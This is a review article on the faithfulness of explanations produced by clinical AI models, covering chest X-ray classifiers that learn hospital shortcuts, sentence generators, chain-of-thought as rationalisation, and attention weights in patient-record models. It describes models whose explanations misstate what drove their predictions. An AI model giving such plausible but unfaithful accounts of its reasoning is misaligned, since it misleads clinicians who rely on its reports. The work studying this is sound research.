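# Faithfulness of explanations that clinical AI models produce together with their predictions

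## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Clinical prediction models take information about a patient, such as an X-ray, laboratory values or the text of a medical record, and output a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Some also output an explanation, which may be a sentence, a set of highlighted passages, a list of scored clinical concepts, or several paragraphs of reasoning. Clinicians may rely on that explanation when deciding whether to act on the prediction. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's prediction. An explanation can be medically correct and convince an expert without being faithful.

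Given a chest X-ray of a patient with fever and a cough, a model might output "pneumonia" together with the sentence "Consolidation in the right lower lobe is consistent with pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air.) Further tests and the course of the illness can show whether the patient has pneumonia. A radiologist can judge whether consolidation is a sound reason to suspect pneumonia and whether the image shows any. But the radiologist cannot tell from the X-ray whether the consolidation led the model to output "pneumonia", because that is a question about the model.

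Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image-recognition networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of these images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

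Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks use such differences by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals but only 0.641 on images from Indiana, because it had learned to use the hospital to predict the disease.

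These networks wrote no explanations, but suppose someone attached a sentence generator to one of them. The sentence about consolidation could be right about both the patient and the medicine while the prediction rested largely on the hospital. Nobody would notice until the model was used on patients elsewhere. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* for the language models that patients consult. These models can give spurious reasoning for a correct answer or a persuasive rationale for a wrong one.

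### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". "Reasoning" here means whatever computation led from the input to the prediction, which need not be humanlike.

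A single model can supply examples of faithful explanations both plausible and implausible. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model that adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient, plus scores for a few pairs of facts:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, each x is a fact such as age or heart rate, each f is a learned curve or table that turns facts into a score, β₀ is a constant, and g puts the expected outcome on a scale where scores can be added. The model makes its prediction by adding these scores, so anyone who reads them gets a faithful explanation. The score for cancer raises the predicted risk, as any doctor would expect, so that explanation is also plausible.

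The score for asthma lowers the predicted risk. This explanation is just as faithful, although no doctor would believe that asthma itself protects patients with pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. If hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, they could send home people who survive only because they are admitted. An implausible explanation can therefore be the most useful kind if it is faithful, because it can reveal such a danger. A rule-based system had exposed the same pattern in the 1990s, and the researchers then kept their more accurate neural networks out of a planned clinical trial. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned.

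The sentence about consolidation would be plausible but unfaithful if the network were actually detecting the hospital. An explanation can also be both implausible and unfaithful, as when a heat map highlights an empty corner of an X-ray and that corner had no effect on the prediction. This probably does less harm than a plausible but unfaithful explanation because a doctor will tend to disregard the map, though she may also disregard a good prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

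Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with reasons written by experts also measures only plausibility, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should differ from what an expert would write. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

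### Joint outputs and post hoc explanations

The model with the consolidation sentence gives a joint output, meaning that the same system produces the prediction and the explanation in the same use. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied afterwards to a model built without one. Many post hoc methods score each part of the input by its importance. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) describes a basic saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the model's output. Other methods cover part of the image and measure how much the output changes.

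Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that an explanation is more faithful because the model itself produces it together with its prediction. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers should test as they would test any post hoc method. Post hoc explanations sometimes pass such tests. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied saliency maps to networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps were faithful on this point, and they exposed a shortcut. In *Machine learning models explanations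 as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) go further and reject any hard division between interpretable models and models that need explaining afterwards, arguing that every model is explainable to some degree.

### How a system can connect prediction and explanation

What a joint output can promise depends on how information flows inside the system. There are four basic arrangements.

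| Arrangement | Flow of information |
|---|---|
| Parallel | input → shared representation → prediction; shared representation → explanation |
| Predict, then explain | input → prediction → explanation, usually with input → explanation as well |
| Explain, then predict, no direct path | input → explanation → prediction |
| Explain, then predict, with a direct path | input → explanation → prediction, and also input → prediction |

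In a **parallel** design, the system turns the X-ray into a set of internal numbers, which one component uses to output the diagnosis and another uses to write the sentence. Although both outputs come from the same set, the diagnosis may depend on numbers that encode the hospital while the sentence depends on numbers that encode the lungs. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, make the general point that a large network can learn to label and to imitate human explanations without using the same information for both.

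Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on T5, a language model that they had trained to write an answer and an explanation in one output. The answer comes first, so the explanation can draw on it as well as on the input. When they added increasing noise to the input, answers and explanations stayed stable up to about the same level and then broke down together. Deleting the words that mattered most for the answer also damaged the explanation, and vice versa. They regard both results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since two outputs can depend on the same words in different ways.

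*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) presents a clinical system that predicts first and then explains. An image network rates ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive. A text generator then receives the image features, all the ratings and the name of one diagnosis, and writes a sentence to explain that diagnosis. The generator therefore has the prediction it is supposed to explain, which a purely parallel system does not ensure. But the prediction is fixed before the writing begins, so the sentence cannot have contributed to it, and the generator can write whatever a radiologist would typically write about such an image.

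Kayser and colleagues reply that errors in the sentence also adjust the image network during training, which pushes the network towards features that support a correct explanation. This does constrain what the features contain, but the classifier may still use different features from those behind the sentence. In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) also object to the training data, because a generator that learns from human-written explanations learns the annotators' reasons, which are least likely to match the model's when the model is wrong. Predicting before explaining is nonetheless the usual order, found in nine of the ten earlier systems for explaining image-based predictions that *WeNLEX* sorts by order.

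**Explain, then predict, with no direct path.** Here the prediction has to pass through the explanation. In the textual version, a selector marks some words of a document and a predictor receives only the marked words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write this as

m(x) = mₚ(mₛ(x) ⊙ x)

where x is the document, mₛ the selector, mₚ the predictor, and ⊙ the operation that blanks out every unmarked word. This gives the strongest guarantee of the four: unmarked words play no part in the predictor's step. Yet the selector has read the whole document, and that leaves two gaps.

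One gap is what Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation. The selector can encode its own prediction in the positions of the words it marks, for example by marking early words for one diagnosis and late words for another, and the predictor can decode the pattern without using what the words mean. To test for such signals, they trained another classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions alone. On news articles in four categories, it guessed right 41.4% of the time for one system, where chance is 25%. They note that this shows the predictor could have used the signal, not that it did. Models that predict from named clinical concepts have a related weakness, called leakage. The other gap arises when the selector has in effect already made the prediction. It might classify a patient as "high risk" because a note mentions a transfer from intensive care, then pass along only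 "fever and productive cough", from which the predictor will reach the same result. The reader sees words that the predictor did use, but not the mention of the transfer that determined the result.

Removing the direct path from input to prediction also lowers accuracy on some tasks. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models human-written explanations for commonsense questions. A model answered 68.6% correctly when it saw the explanation and answer choices without the question, and 80.8% when it also saw the question. The gap was about one percentage point on a task whose annotators had been told to write self-contained explanations. Designers who care about accuracy therefore have a reason to give the model the input along with the explanation.

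Language models that write out a chain of thought explain before they predict, but the answer can draw directly on the question as well as on the written steps. Because the steps come first, they can influence the answer, but they do not necessarily do so. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, point out that a language model's design allows all these connections, but the model may use only some of them in practice. In a causal chain, the written steps fully determine the answer. In a common-cause structure, the prompt drives both the steps and the answer, and the steps are a rationalisation. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, behaved like a causal chain on school word problems and like a common-cause structure on long additions. Even for a single model, finding out which of the possible influences operate therefore takes an experiment on the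 task in question.

### Degrees and levels of faithfulness

Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any explanation short enough to read. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 parameters, so a sentence about it has to leave out nearly everything. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that critics will always be able to find some input on which an explanation method fails, and that calling a method "not faithful" on that basis teaches little. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For example, a method might describe a chest X-ray model well on clear cases of pneumonia but badly on X-rays from portable scanners. A hospital could do much more with that information than with an average over all images.

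Faithfulness also depends on the level at which an explanation describes the model. "The opacity in the right lower lobe raised the pneumonia score" is a claim about the input, which one can test by editing the opacity out of the image. "The model's consolidation score raised its pneumonia score" is a claim about an intermediate concept. A claim that particular units in a layer carried the signal is about internal activations. An explanation can be true at one of these levels and misleading at another. Suppose a model computes its pneumonia score entirely from its consolidation score, but the consolidation score responds to the metal token in the corner. The concept-level explanation is then correct, but a doctor would be wrong to take it to mean that the model detected consolidation in the lung.

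*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a chain of steps from input to prediction and asks how many of those steps a piece of evidence covers, and how much of each. In the example with the token, the concept scores cover the last step completely but none of the earlier ones.

### Common datasets

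Research on clinical explanations repeatedly uses three datasets. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of chest X-rays with 227,827 radiology reports, from which Kayser and colleagues extracted about 38,000 sentences that explain a diagnosis. VQA-RAD contains radiology images, questions that clinicians wrote about them, and reference answers.

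## Written explanations attached to image classifiers

Kayser and colleagues built a chest X-ray system that justifies each diagnosis with a natural-language explanation, a sentence or short text giving the reason for a prediction. They trained it on MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of 38,003 sentences they extracted from MIMIC-CXR. Four years later, Rio-Torto and colleagues knew of no other dataset of explanations for chest X-ray classification.

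### Learning from radiologists' sentences

Kayser and colleagues started from 1,383,533 sentences. They dropped those that mention earlier scans, recommendations or technical details, because a single image cannot support such statements. The labeling program CheXbert then identified which of 14 findings each remaining sentence mentions. With a radiologist's help, the researchers mapped which findings can serve as evidence for which diagnoses and wrote 12 rules for picking out explanations. If a sentence mentions consolidation and pneumonia, for instance, consolidation counts as evidence and pneumonia as the diagnosis. Less clear combinations qualify only if the sentence also contains a phrase such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". One of the researchers checked 100 of the extracted sentences and judged 92 correct.

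In the system that they trained on these sentences, the text generator receives the image network's features h (a set of internal numbers), its ratings Y of all ten findings, and the name of one diagnosis d that the network has rated as uncertain or positive. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors:

L = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, h, Y, d)

Here wₜ is the t-th word of the radiologist's sentence. The loss is small when the generator gives a high probability to each word the radiologist wrote.

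This formula does not depend on how the network arrived at Y. Suppose the network rated the image positive for pneumonia because of the metal token in the corner, while the radiologist wrote about consolidation. A generator that described the token would be faithful, but it would have a much larger loss than one that described consolidation.

Wrong predictions add another problem because the generator has learned only to give good reasons for a diagnosis. During training, it receives the diagnosis from the radiologist's report and learns from the radiologist's own justification of it. In use, it receives the network's prediction instead. If the network predicts pneumonia in a healthy patient, the generator has to explain a disease that is not there.

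Kayser and colleagues tried three explanation generators. Two, RATCHET and TieNet, were adapted from systems that write X-ray reports, and the third was based on the language model GPT-2. The image network alone reached an AUC of 0.652. Training it with RATCHET raised the AUC to 0.664, but training it with TieNet lowered it to 0.646, and with GPT-2 to 0.625.

One clinician then rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) without knowing who or what had written them. RATCHET's sentences averaged 2.90, GPT-2's 2.66 and TieNet's 2.60. The radiologists' own sentences averaged only 3.20, mainly because the clinician disagreed with the radiologists, sometimes for lack of information about the patient.

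An automatic score measured how often a generated sentence cited exactly the same evidence as the radiologist's sentence. The three systems scored between 74.7% and 78.0%. But "lung opacity" is the evidence in about 77% of the dataset, so a generator could score about as well by mentioning an opacity every time. Kayser and colleagues noticed the problem themselves, as TieNet had the best score but the worst rating from the clinician.

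These explanation scores cover only diagnoses that the network got right. The researchers never altered an X-ray to see whether the evidence in the sentence had affected the prediction, so their results concern accuracy and plausibility but do not test faithfulness.

### What a shared encoder guarantees

The best argument that these sentences might still be faithful remains Kayser and colleagues' reply that errors in the sentence also train the encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features for both the prediction and the explanation. Kayser still relies on this argument in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, while accepting that the prediction in such a system "does not directly rely on the generated explanation".

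A small example shows how weak this constraint is. Let the encoder produce just two numbers: o, which is 1 if the lung contains an opacity, and s, which is 1 if the X-ray comes from a hospital with many pneumonia patients. The classifier adds them up with weights:

pneumonia score = 1·o + 4·s

The generator uses only o, and writes "opacity suggests pneumonia" whenever o is 1. Its sentences match the radiologists', so the explanation loss is small. The loss forces the encoder to record the opacity, but the classifier can still give the hospital, s, four times as much weight. The classifier would have to change if the encoder discarded s, but the loss doesn't push the encoder to do so, because the generator can ignore s.

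An explanation can be factually correct and still unfaithful. Kayser's thesis gives the example of a model that explains a prediction of pneumonia with "Right lower lung opacity suggests pneumonia". The patient does have an opacity there, but internally the model has placed it on the left.

TieNet, in its original form, has a stronger connection between text and prediction. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *TieNet*, designed it to write a report on an X-ray and then to use that report in classifying the image. Kayser and colleagues reversed this order in their version. The original writes one word at a time, and updates a set of internal numbers, the hidden state hₜ, at each word:

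hₜ = LSTM([wₜ, aₜ, X], hₜ₋₁)

LSTM is the type of network that does the updating, wₜ is the current word, X represents the image features, and aₜ is a map of the regions to emphasize. The classifier combines a summary of all the hidden states with a summary of the image features.

The image summary is a direct path from the X-ray to the prediction. The hidden states, which the classifier also uses, are a less obvious path. Information from the X-ray enters the hidden state at every word, so the states can carry information about the image that is not expressed in the words a reader sees.

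On three test sets, TieNet's average AUC was 0.748, 0.719 and 0.798, against 0.722, 0.687 and 0.741 for an earlier classifier that used images alone. The written report may have helped, but TieNet also learned from real reports during training and pooled its image features differently, and either could account for the gain. A direct test, which Wang and colleagues did not report, would be to give the classifier the hidden states from another patient's report and see whether the prediction changes.

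Some of their sample reports would make poor explanations in any case. One describes pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides, then states that there is no pleural effusion, and ends with "new pleural effusions".

### Agreement with the dataset as a definition of faithfulness

Some research claims faithfulness using a different definition. *Pathologist-Like Explanations Unveiled* (Pal, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) presents HemaX, a system that classifies white blood cells into ten types. One shared network processes the image, and separate branches output the cell type, the outlines of the cell's parts, and four attributes that pathologists use: granularity, cytoplasm color, nucleus shape, and size relative to red blood cells. A fifth attribute, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, comes from the outlines. Pal and colleagues call these attributes the explanation, although the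 branch that outputs the cell type does not use them.

To measure faithfulness, they compare two probability distributions:

Â = Pr(E | C = ĉ) and A = Pr(E | C = c)

If most neutrophils in the dataset have granules, then most cells that HemaX classifies as neutrophils should come with the explanation "granular". For each cell type, the researchers plotted the distribution of explanations among cells predicted to be that type and among cells that truly are that type. They found the two distributions very similar and concluded that the explanations are faithful.

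A trivial program could pass this test by looking up how often each attribute occurs with the predicted cell type in the dataset and drawing attributes at random in those proportions. The two distributions would match, although the attributes would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked or even with the cell in the picture. Conversely, if a classifier recognized neutrophils by some quirk of the staining, explanations correctly mentioning that quirk would fail the test, because the dataset contains no such association. The test measures whether the explanations fit hematology as the dataset records it, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

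Pal and colleagues then checked whether the explanations depend on the predicted cell type. A senior hematologist judged the attributes HemaX gave for cells it had classified correctly and for cells it had misclassified. Nucleus shape was right for 93.51% of the correctly classified cells and 87.50% of the misclassified ones, and cytoplasm color for 84.42% and 75.00%. The percentages fit groups of 77 and 16 cells, so the second group is very small. The researchers present this as a strength, saying the system learned both tasks "independently".

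Independence between the attributes and the cell type counts against faithfulness. In this design, the attributes do not feed into the cell type prediction, and the hematologist's results are what one would expect from a network that learned to predict the two separately from one encoder. Still, correct attributes with a wrong cell type do not prove that the two are unconnected, because different types can share attributes.

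### Training sentences against the classifier

Rio-Torto and colleagues designed WeNLEX to tie the sentence to the classifier more directly. A text encoder receives the image features, all the ratings and the name of one diagnosis. It outputs an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a decoder can turn into a sentence. During training, another network turns the embedding into a picture, and the classifier processes it as if it were an X-ray. If the sentence describes what influences the classifier, the picture should affect the classifier much as the original X-ray did.

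Three losses enforce this. The reconstruction loss is the distance between the features of the original X-ray and the average features of the pictures:

L = ‖ f(x) − (1/K) Σₖ f(g(eₖ)) ‖

where x is the X-ray, f extracts the classifier's features, g turns an embedding into a picture, and e₁ to e_K are the embeddings for the K diagnoses that the classifier made. The classification loss requires each picture to produce the classifier's original rating for its diagnosis, even if that rating was wrong. This is an important difference from MIMIC-NLE, where the radiologist was always the standard.

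The plausibility loss keeps the sentences readable by comparing generated embeddings a with embeddings b of real explanations:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

The function k measures how similar two embeddings are, and E is the average over pairs. The result approaches zero as the generated sentences, as a group, become more like the real ones. WeNLEX needs only five real sentences for each of seven diagnoses, and none of them has to belong to the X-ray being explained. The researchers also tried an adversarial version of this loss, in which a second network learns to distinguish real from generated embeddings.

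These losses use the classifier in training, but a system can satisfy them without being faithful. A sentence that only names the diagnosis might be enough for the classification loss, because g can learn which picture makes the classifier output "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue). The reconstruction loss uses 401,408 features from a fairly early stage of the classifier, and many of them may have no influence on the final prediction. Both losses also act on the embedding, which may contain information that the decoder does not put into words.

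### The deletion test

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether WeNLEX is more faithful in practice. The main one is an ablation, which here means removing part of the image to see whether the prediction changes. The researchers gave each X-ray and its explanation to CheXagent, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and writes text), and asked it to draw boxes around the regions that the explanation describes. They then masked those regions and ran the classifier again. If the explanation was faithful, the prediction should change.

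They compared WeNLEX with their earlier, fully supervised system, which learns from one human-written sentence per diagnosis (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2024, *Parameter-Efficient Generation of Natural Language Explanations for Chest X-ray Classification*).

| System | Classifier AUC | Decisions changed by masking | Average change in score | Evidence score (F1) | Diagnosis recovered from sentence alone | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Similarity to human sentences |
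|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised baseline | 0.641 | 97.63% | 0.565 | 10.37 | 89.97% | 8.79 | 48.00 |
| WeNLEX post hoc, adversarial plausibility loss only | 0.651 | 94.72% | 0.267 | 4.88 | 71.77% | 41.58 | 36.21 |
| WeNLEX post hoc, MMD loss only | 0.651 | 91.95% | 0.319 | 7.60 | 86.89% | 10.36 | 50.39 |
| The same, with reconstruction loss | 0.651 | 92.48% | 0.324 | 9.30 | 77.84% | 2.67 | 47.50 |
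| The same, with reconstruction and classification losses | 0.651 | 91.48% | 0.333 | 9.40 | 90.46% | 4.04 | 47.35 |
| WeNLEX trained together with the classifier | 0.673 | 95.65% | 0.320 | 10.61 | 91.21% | 1.92 | 45.38 |

The fully supervised baseline scored higher than the best version of WeNLEX on the deletion test, although Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that full supervision produces plausible but unfaithful explanations. Masking the regions in the baseline's explanations changed 97.63% of decisions, compared with 95.65% for WeNLEX, and moved the classifier's score for the diagnosis by 0.565, compared with 0.320. Either the supervised explanations are more faithful than the researchers believe, or the test does not measure faithfulness very well.

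The percentage of changed decisions probably has more to do with the classifier's reaction to masking than with what the sentences say. The baseline has its own classifier, which may be more sensitive to masking, so comparing it with WeNLEX does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the models. The four post hoc versions avoid this problem because they explain the same 1,038 predictions of the same classifier. Among these, the version with the adversarial loss changed the most decisions (94.72%), even though it had the lowest evidence score and wrote by far the most repetitive sentences, which were nearly identical for different patients.

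The gains from the new losses are also small compared with the variation between runs. Adding the reconstruction loss raised the share of changed decisions by 0.53 percentage points, from 91.95% to 92.48%, which Rio-Torto and colleagues count as an improvement in faithfulness. But when they repeated the full post hoc version with three random starting points, it averaged 92.14%. That is 0.66 points above the 91.48% reported for the same version in the main table, a larger difference than the gain from the reconstruction loss.

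What the test most needs is a control. Rio-Torto and colleagues report no results for masking random regions. A classifier that has never seen an X-ray with a blank rectangle may change its decision wherever the rectangle is, and large boxes will change more decisions than small ones. DeGrave and colleagues dealt with this in their study of COVID-19 detectors by comparing side markers with random patches of the same size. The equivalent here would be

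effect of the explanation = change after masking the described region − average change after masking random regions of equal size

The change in 91% to 98% of decisions is much stronger evidence if random masks would have changed 20% than if they would have changed 90%. Even a large difference would show only that the explanation points to a region that influences the classifier's decision. For example, CheXagent could draw the same box for "opacity at the left base" and "fluid at the left base", although at most one of them may describe what the classifier detected.

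The evidence score has a different flaw. It uses CheXbert to check whether an explanation mentions the findings that the classifier predicted, such as lung opacity. The F1 in the table combines precision, the share of mentioned findings that the classifier predicted, with recall, the share of predicted findings that the explanation mentions. Comparing explanations with the classifier's findings makes more sense than comparing them with the radiologist's, but the generator receives the classifier's findings as input and could get a perfect score by copying them. And since the classifier rates evidence and diagnoses in parallel, a lung opacity rating need not have contributed to a diagnosis of pneumonia. No system scored above 10.61 out of 100, so the explanations mostly failed to match even the evidence given to the generator. However, the average gives rare findings as much weight as common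 ones, which lowers the score.

Rio-Torto and colleagues also asked CheXagent to work out the classifier's diagnosis with and without the explanation. It matched the classifier in about 80% to 83% of cases from the X-ray alone and in up to 91.21% from the explanation alone. But these explanations usually name the diagnosis, so CheXagent could take it directly from the text.

Other researchers start from the classifier's internal activity instead of human sentences. *CAuSE* (2025) trains a language model to write explanations from the hidden states of a frozen classifier, using a loss meant to enforce a causal match between the two models. Tang and Zhong (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, break down the features of a chest X-ray classifier into separate visual patterns. They planned to have a large multimodal model describe these patterns in words, but had not yet done so. That step would bring back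 part of the original problem, because a fluent description can be wrong about what a pattern responds to.

### When the label and the report disagree

Many newer systems output a full report along with their labels. Checking whether the two agree is simpler than the deletion test. If a system labels an image "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) but its report rules that out, the report cannot explain the label.

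Standard evaluations miss cases where a model's written report contradicts its labels. *CRRG-CLIP* (Xu, Markchom and Liang, 2025) describes a system with one module that writes reports and another that classifies X-rays. The paper evaluates the reports by how much their wording overlaps with human reports, and the labels by AUC. Both scores could be excellent even if the two outputs contradicted each other on individual patients.

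Researchers have to define contradictions before they can count them. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares reports with a classifier's scores for nine findings. A score of at least 0.6 counts as high and one of at most 0.2 as low, while scores in between never trigger a warning. If the score for effusion is high but the report does not mention effusion, for example, that counts as an omission. The thresholds matter because a cautious report and an uncertain score can differ without either being wrong.

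Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose and Describe*, measured disagreement between a model's answers and its own reports. They asked five medical vision-language models a yes-or-no question about each of 18 findings on chest CT scans, then asked for a report on the same scans. All five did better on the questions, by 6.9 to 25.0 F1 points. HuluMed-7B had the widest gap. It recognized 87.2% of the findings present when asked directly but mentioned only 15.4% of them in its reports.

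Part of this gap comes from a tendency to answer yes. Only 33.4% of HuluMed-7B's positive answers were right, compared with 52.5% of the findings in its reports. Still, the same network gave two very different descriptions of the patient from the same scan, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared encoder keeps outputs consistent. A doctor who read the report as an explanation of the yes-or-no answers would find that it didn't mention most of them.

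The researchers narrowed the gap by training models to list the positive findings before writing the report. In a model that had not been trained on medical questions, this raised the F1 of the reports from 15.9 to 39.0. The list contained 48.1% of the findings present and the report contained 47.3%, so the report seems to have kept most of the list. *A Chain of Diagnosis Framework for Accurate and Explainable Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes a similar system, which answers diagnostic questions, uses a language model to write the report from the answers, and uses another module to match each sentence to an answer.

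Designs like these make the text depend on the diagnoses, which prevents many contradictions but does not reveal what in the image produced the diagnoses. Correcting a report after it is generated has the same limitation. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) checks each finding in a generated report against a separate image classifier and its heat maps, and deletes any it cannot confirm. The corrected report may well be more accurate, but it now reflects the agreement of two models and still does not show how the first model reached its findings.

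Contradictions can also occur inside a report. Radiology reports have a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression section, which gives the diagnoses. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the findings written by seven vision-language models imply the diagnoses that the same models wrote. They translated the findings into logical statements and combined them with medical rules that clinicians had checked. A diagnosis counts as supported if it cannot be false when the statements and rules are all true.

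In reports by Llava-Vicuna-7B, the findings supported only 47% of the diagnoses. For MedGemma-27B the figure was 79%, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it was 94%. Qwen3-VL-8B achieved this partly by saying little, since it stated only 43% of the diagnoses that its findings implied. (Singh and colleagues also report "soundness" values of 0.96 to 0.99, but they define soundness by the same formula as precision, so it is unclear why the values are so much higher.)

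Deleting the unsupported diagnoses raised precision, but every model also lost some correct ones. On one dataset, Lingshu-7B's recall fell by 9.2 percentage points. Nothing in the models' written findings had implied these correct diagnoses. The rules may have been incomplete, and the method treats every finding that the model did not mention as absent. But another likely reason is that the model drew the diagnosis directly from the image rather than from its findings section, even though that section reads like the basis for the diagnosis.

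Agreement between outputs is even weaker evidence when the model does not use the image to produce them. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) measured how often rewording a question changed the answers of five configurations of medical vision-language models on two chest X-ray datasets. The most consistent models also most often gave the same answer when the X-ray was removed. Such a model could give a stable diagnosis and a matching sentence about the right lower lobe without basing either on the X-ray.

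## Attention weights and selected passages in patient-record models

Many patient-record models explain a prediction by highlighting parts of the record, such as a visit, a diagnosis or a few words in a note. They often use attention, a mechanism that gives each part of the input a weight and bases the prediction on the weighted sum. These weights have a better claim to faithfulness than a generated sentence because the model uses them to calculate the prediction, but they describe only one step of that calculation.

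### RETAIN: weights over visits

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at each of a patient's visits. The model turns the codes from visit j into a list of numbers vⱼ. Two recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) then go through the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single weight αⱼ for each visit, and the other produces a list of weights βⱼ for the individual numbers in vⱼ. The model combines them into a score, which it converts into a risk:

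score = W(Σⱼ αⱼ βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and W and b are learned constants. Since vⱼ is a plain sum over the codes recorded at the visit, the score splits into one contribution for each code k at each visit j:

contribution = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ wₖ) xⱼₖ

where wₖ is the list of numbers for code k, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the visit includes that code and 0 if not. The contributions and b add up to exactly the model's score.

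The formula treats the weights as fixed, so it omits how the model arrived at them. Both recurrent networks process the whole record, so any code can change the weights on all the others. In a simplified example that leaves out β and b, a patient has two visits. Valve disease at one visit has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.8, and a skin disorder at the other has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.2. The score is 1.6, and the formula gives the skin disorder a contribution of 0. But the visit weights always add up to 1, so without the skin visit the valve disease would have a weight of 1 and the score would be 2. The skin visit therefore lowers the score by 0.4.

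Choi and colleagues present a patient who had skin problems for some time, then heart problems. The model estimated a 24.7% risk of heart failure, which fell to 9.0% when they reversed the order of the visits. The codes and their values were the same, so the entire difference came from the weights. They rightly count this as a strength, because recent heart problems should matter more than old ones. But the contributions calculated for each code do not show that a code counted for more because it was recent.

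Choi and colleagues also added two heart drugs to the record, which lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. The drugs' own contributions were negative, and the drugs also reduced the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. Part of the drugs' effect was therefore counted in the contributions of other codes. To measure a code's full effect, one would have to delete it, let the networks recompute the weights, and compare the scores.

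This partial explanation cost no accuracy. RETAIN's AUC was 0.871, the same as that of an ordinary recurrent network, while logistic regression reached 0.790.

### CAML: weights over words

Hospitals label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use for billing among other things. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, presented CAML, a model that assigns these codes to discharge summaries. It turns every window of ten words into a list of numbers hₙ. For each of 8,922 codes ℓ, it then computes a separate set of attention weights and a probability:

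αₗ = softmax(Hᵀuₗ)

ŷₗ = σ(βₗ · Σₙ αₗₙhₙ + bₗ)

H contains all the hₙ, and uₗ, βₗ and bₗ are constants the model learns for the code. Softmax produces positive weights that add up to 1, and σ turns the score into a probability. The explanation for a code is the passage with the largest weight.

The window with the largest weight is not necessarily the strongest evidence for the code. Each window adds its weight αₗₙ times βₗ · hₙ to the score, and βₗ · hₙ can be negative. "No history of diabetes" could have the largest weight for the diabetes code because it is the strongest evidence against assigning that code.

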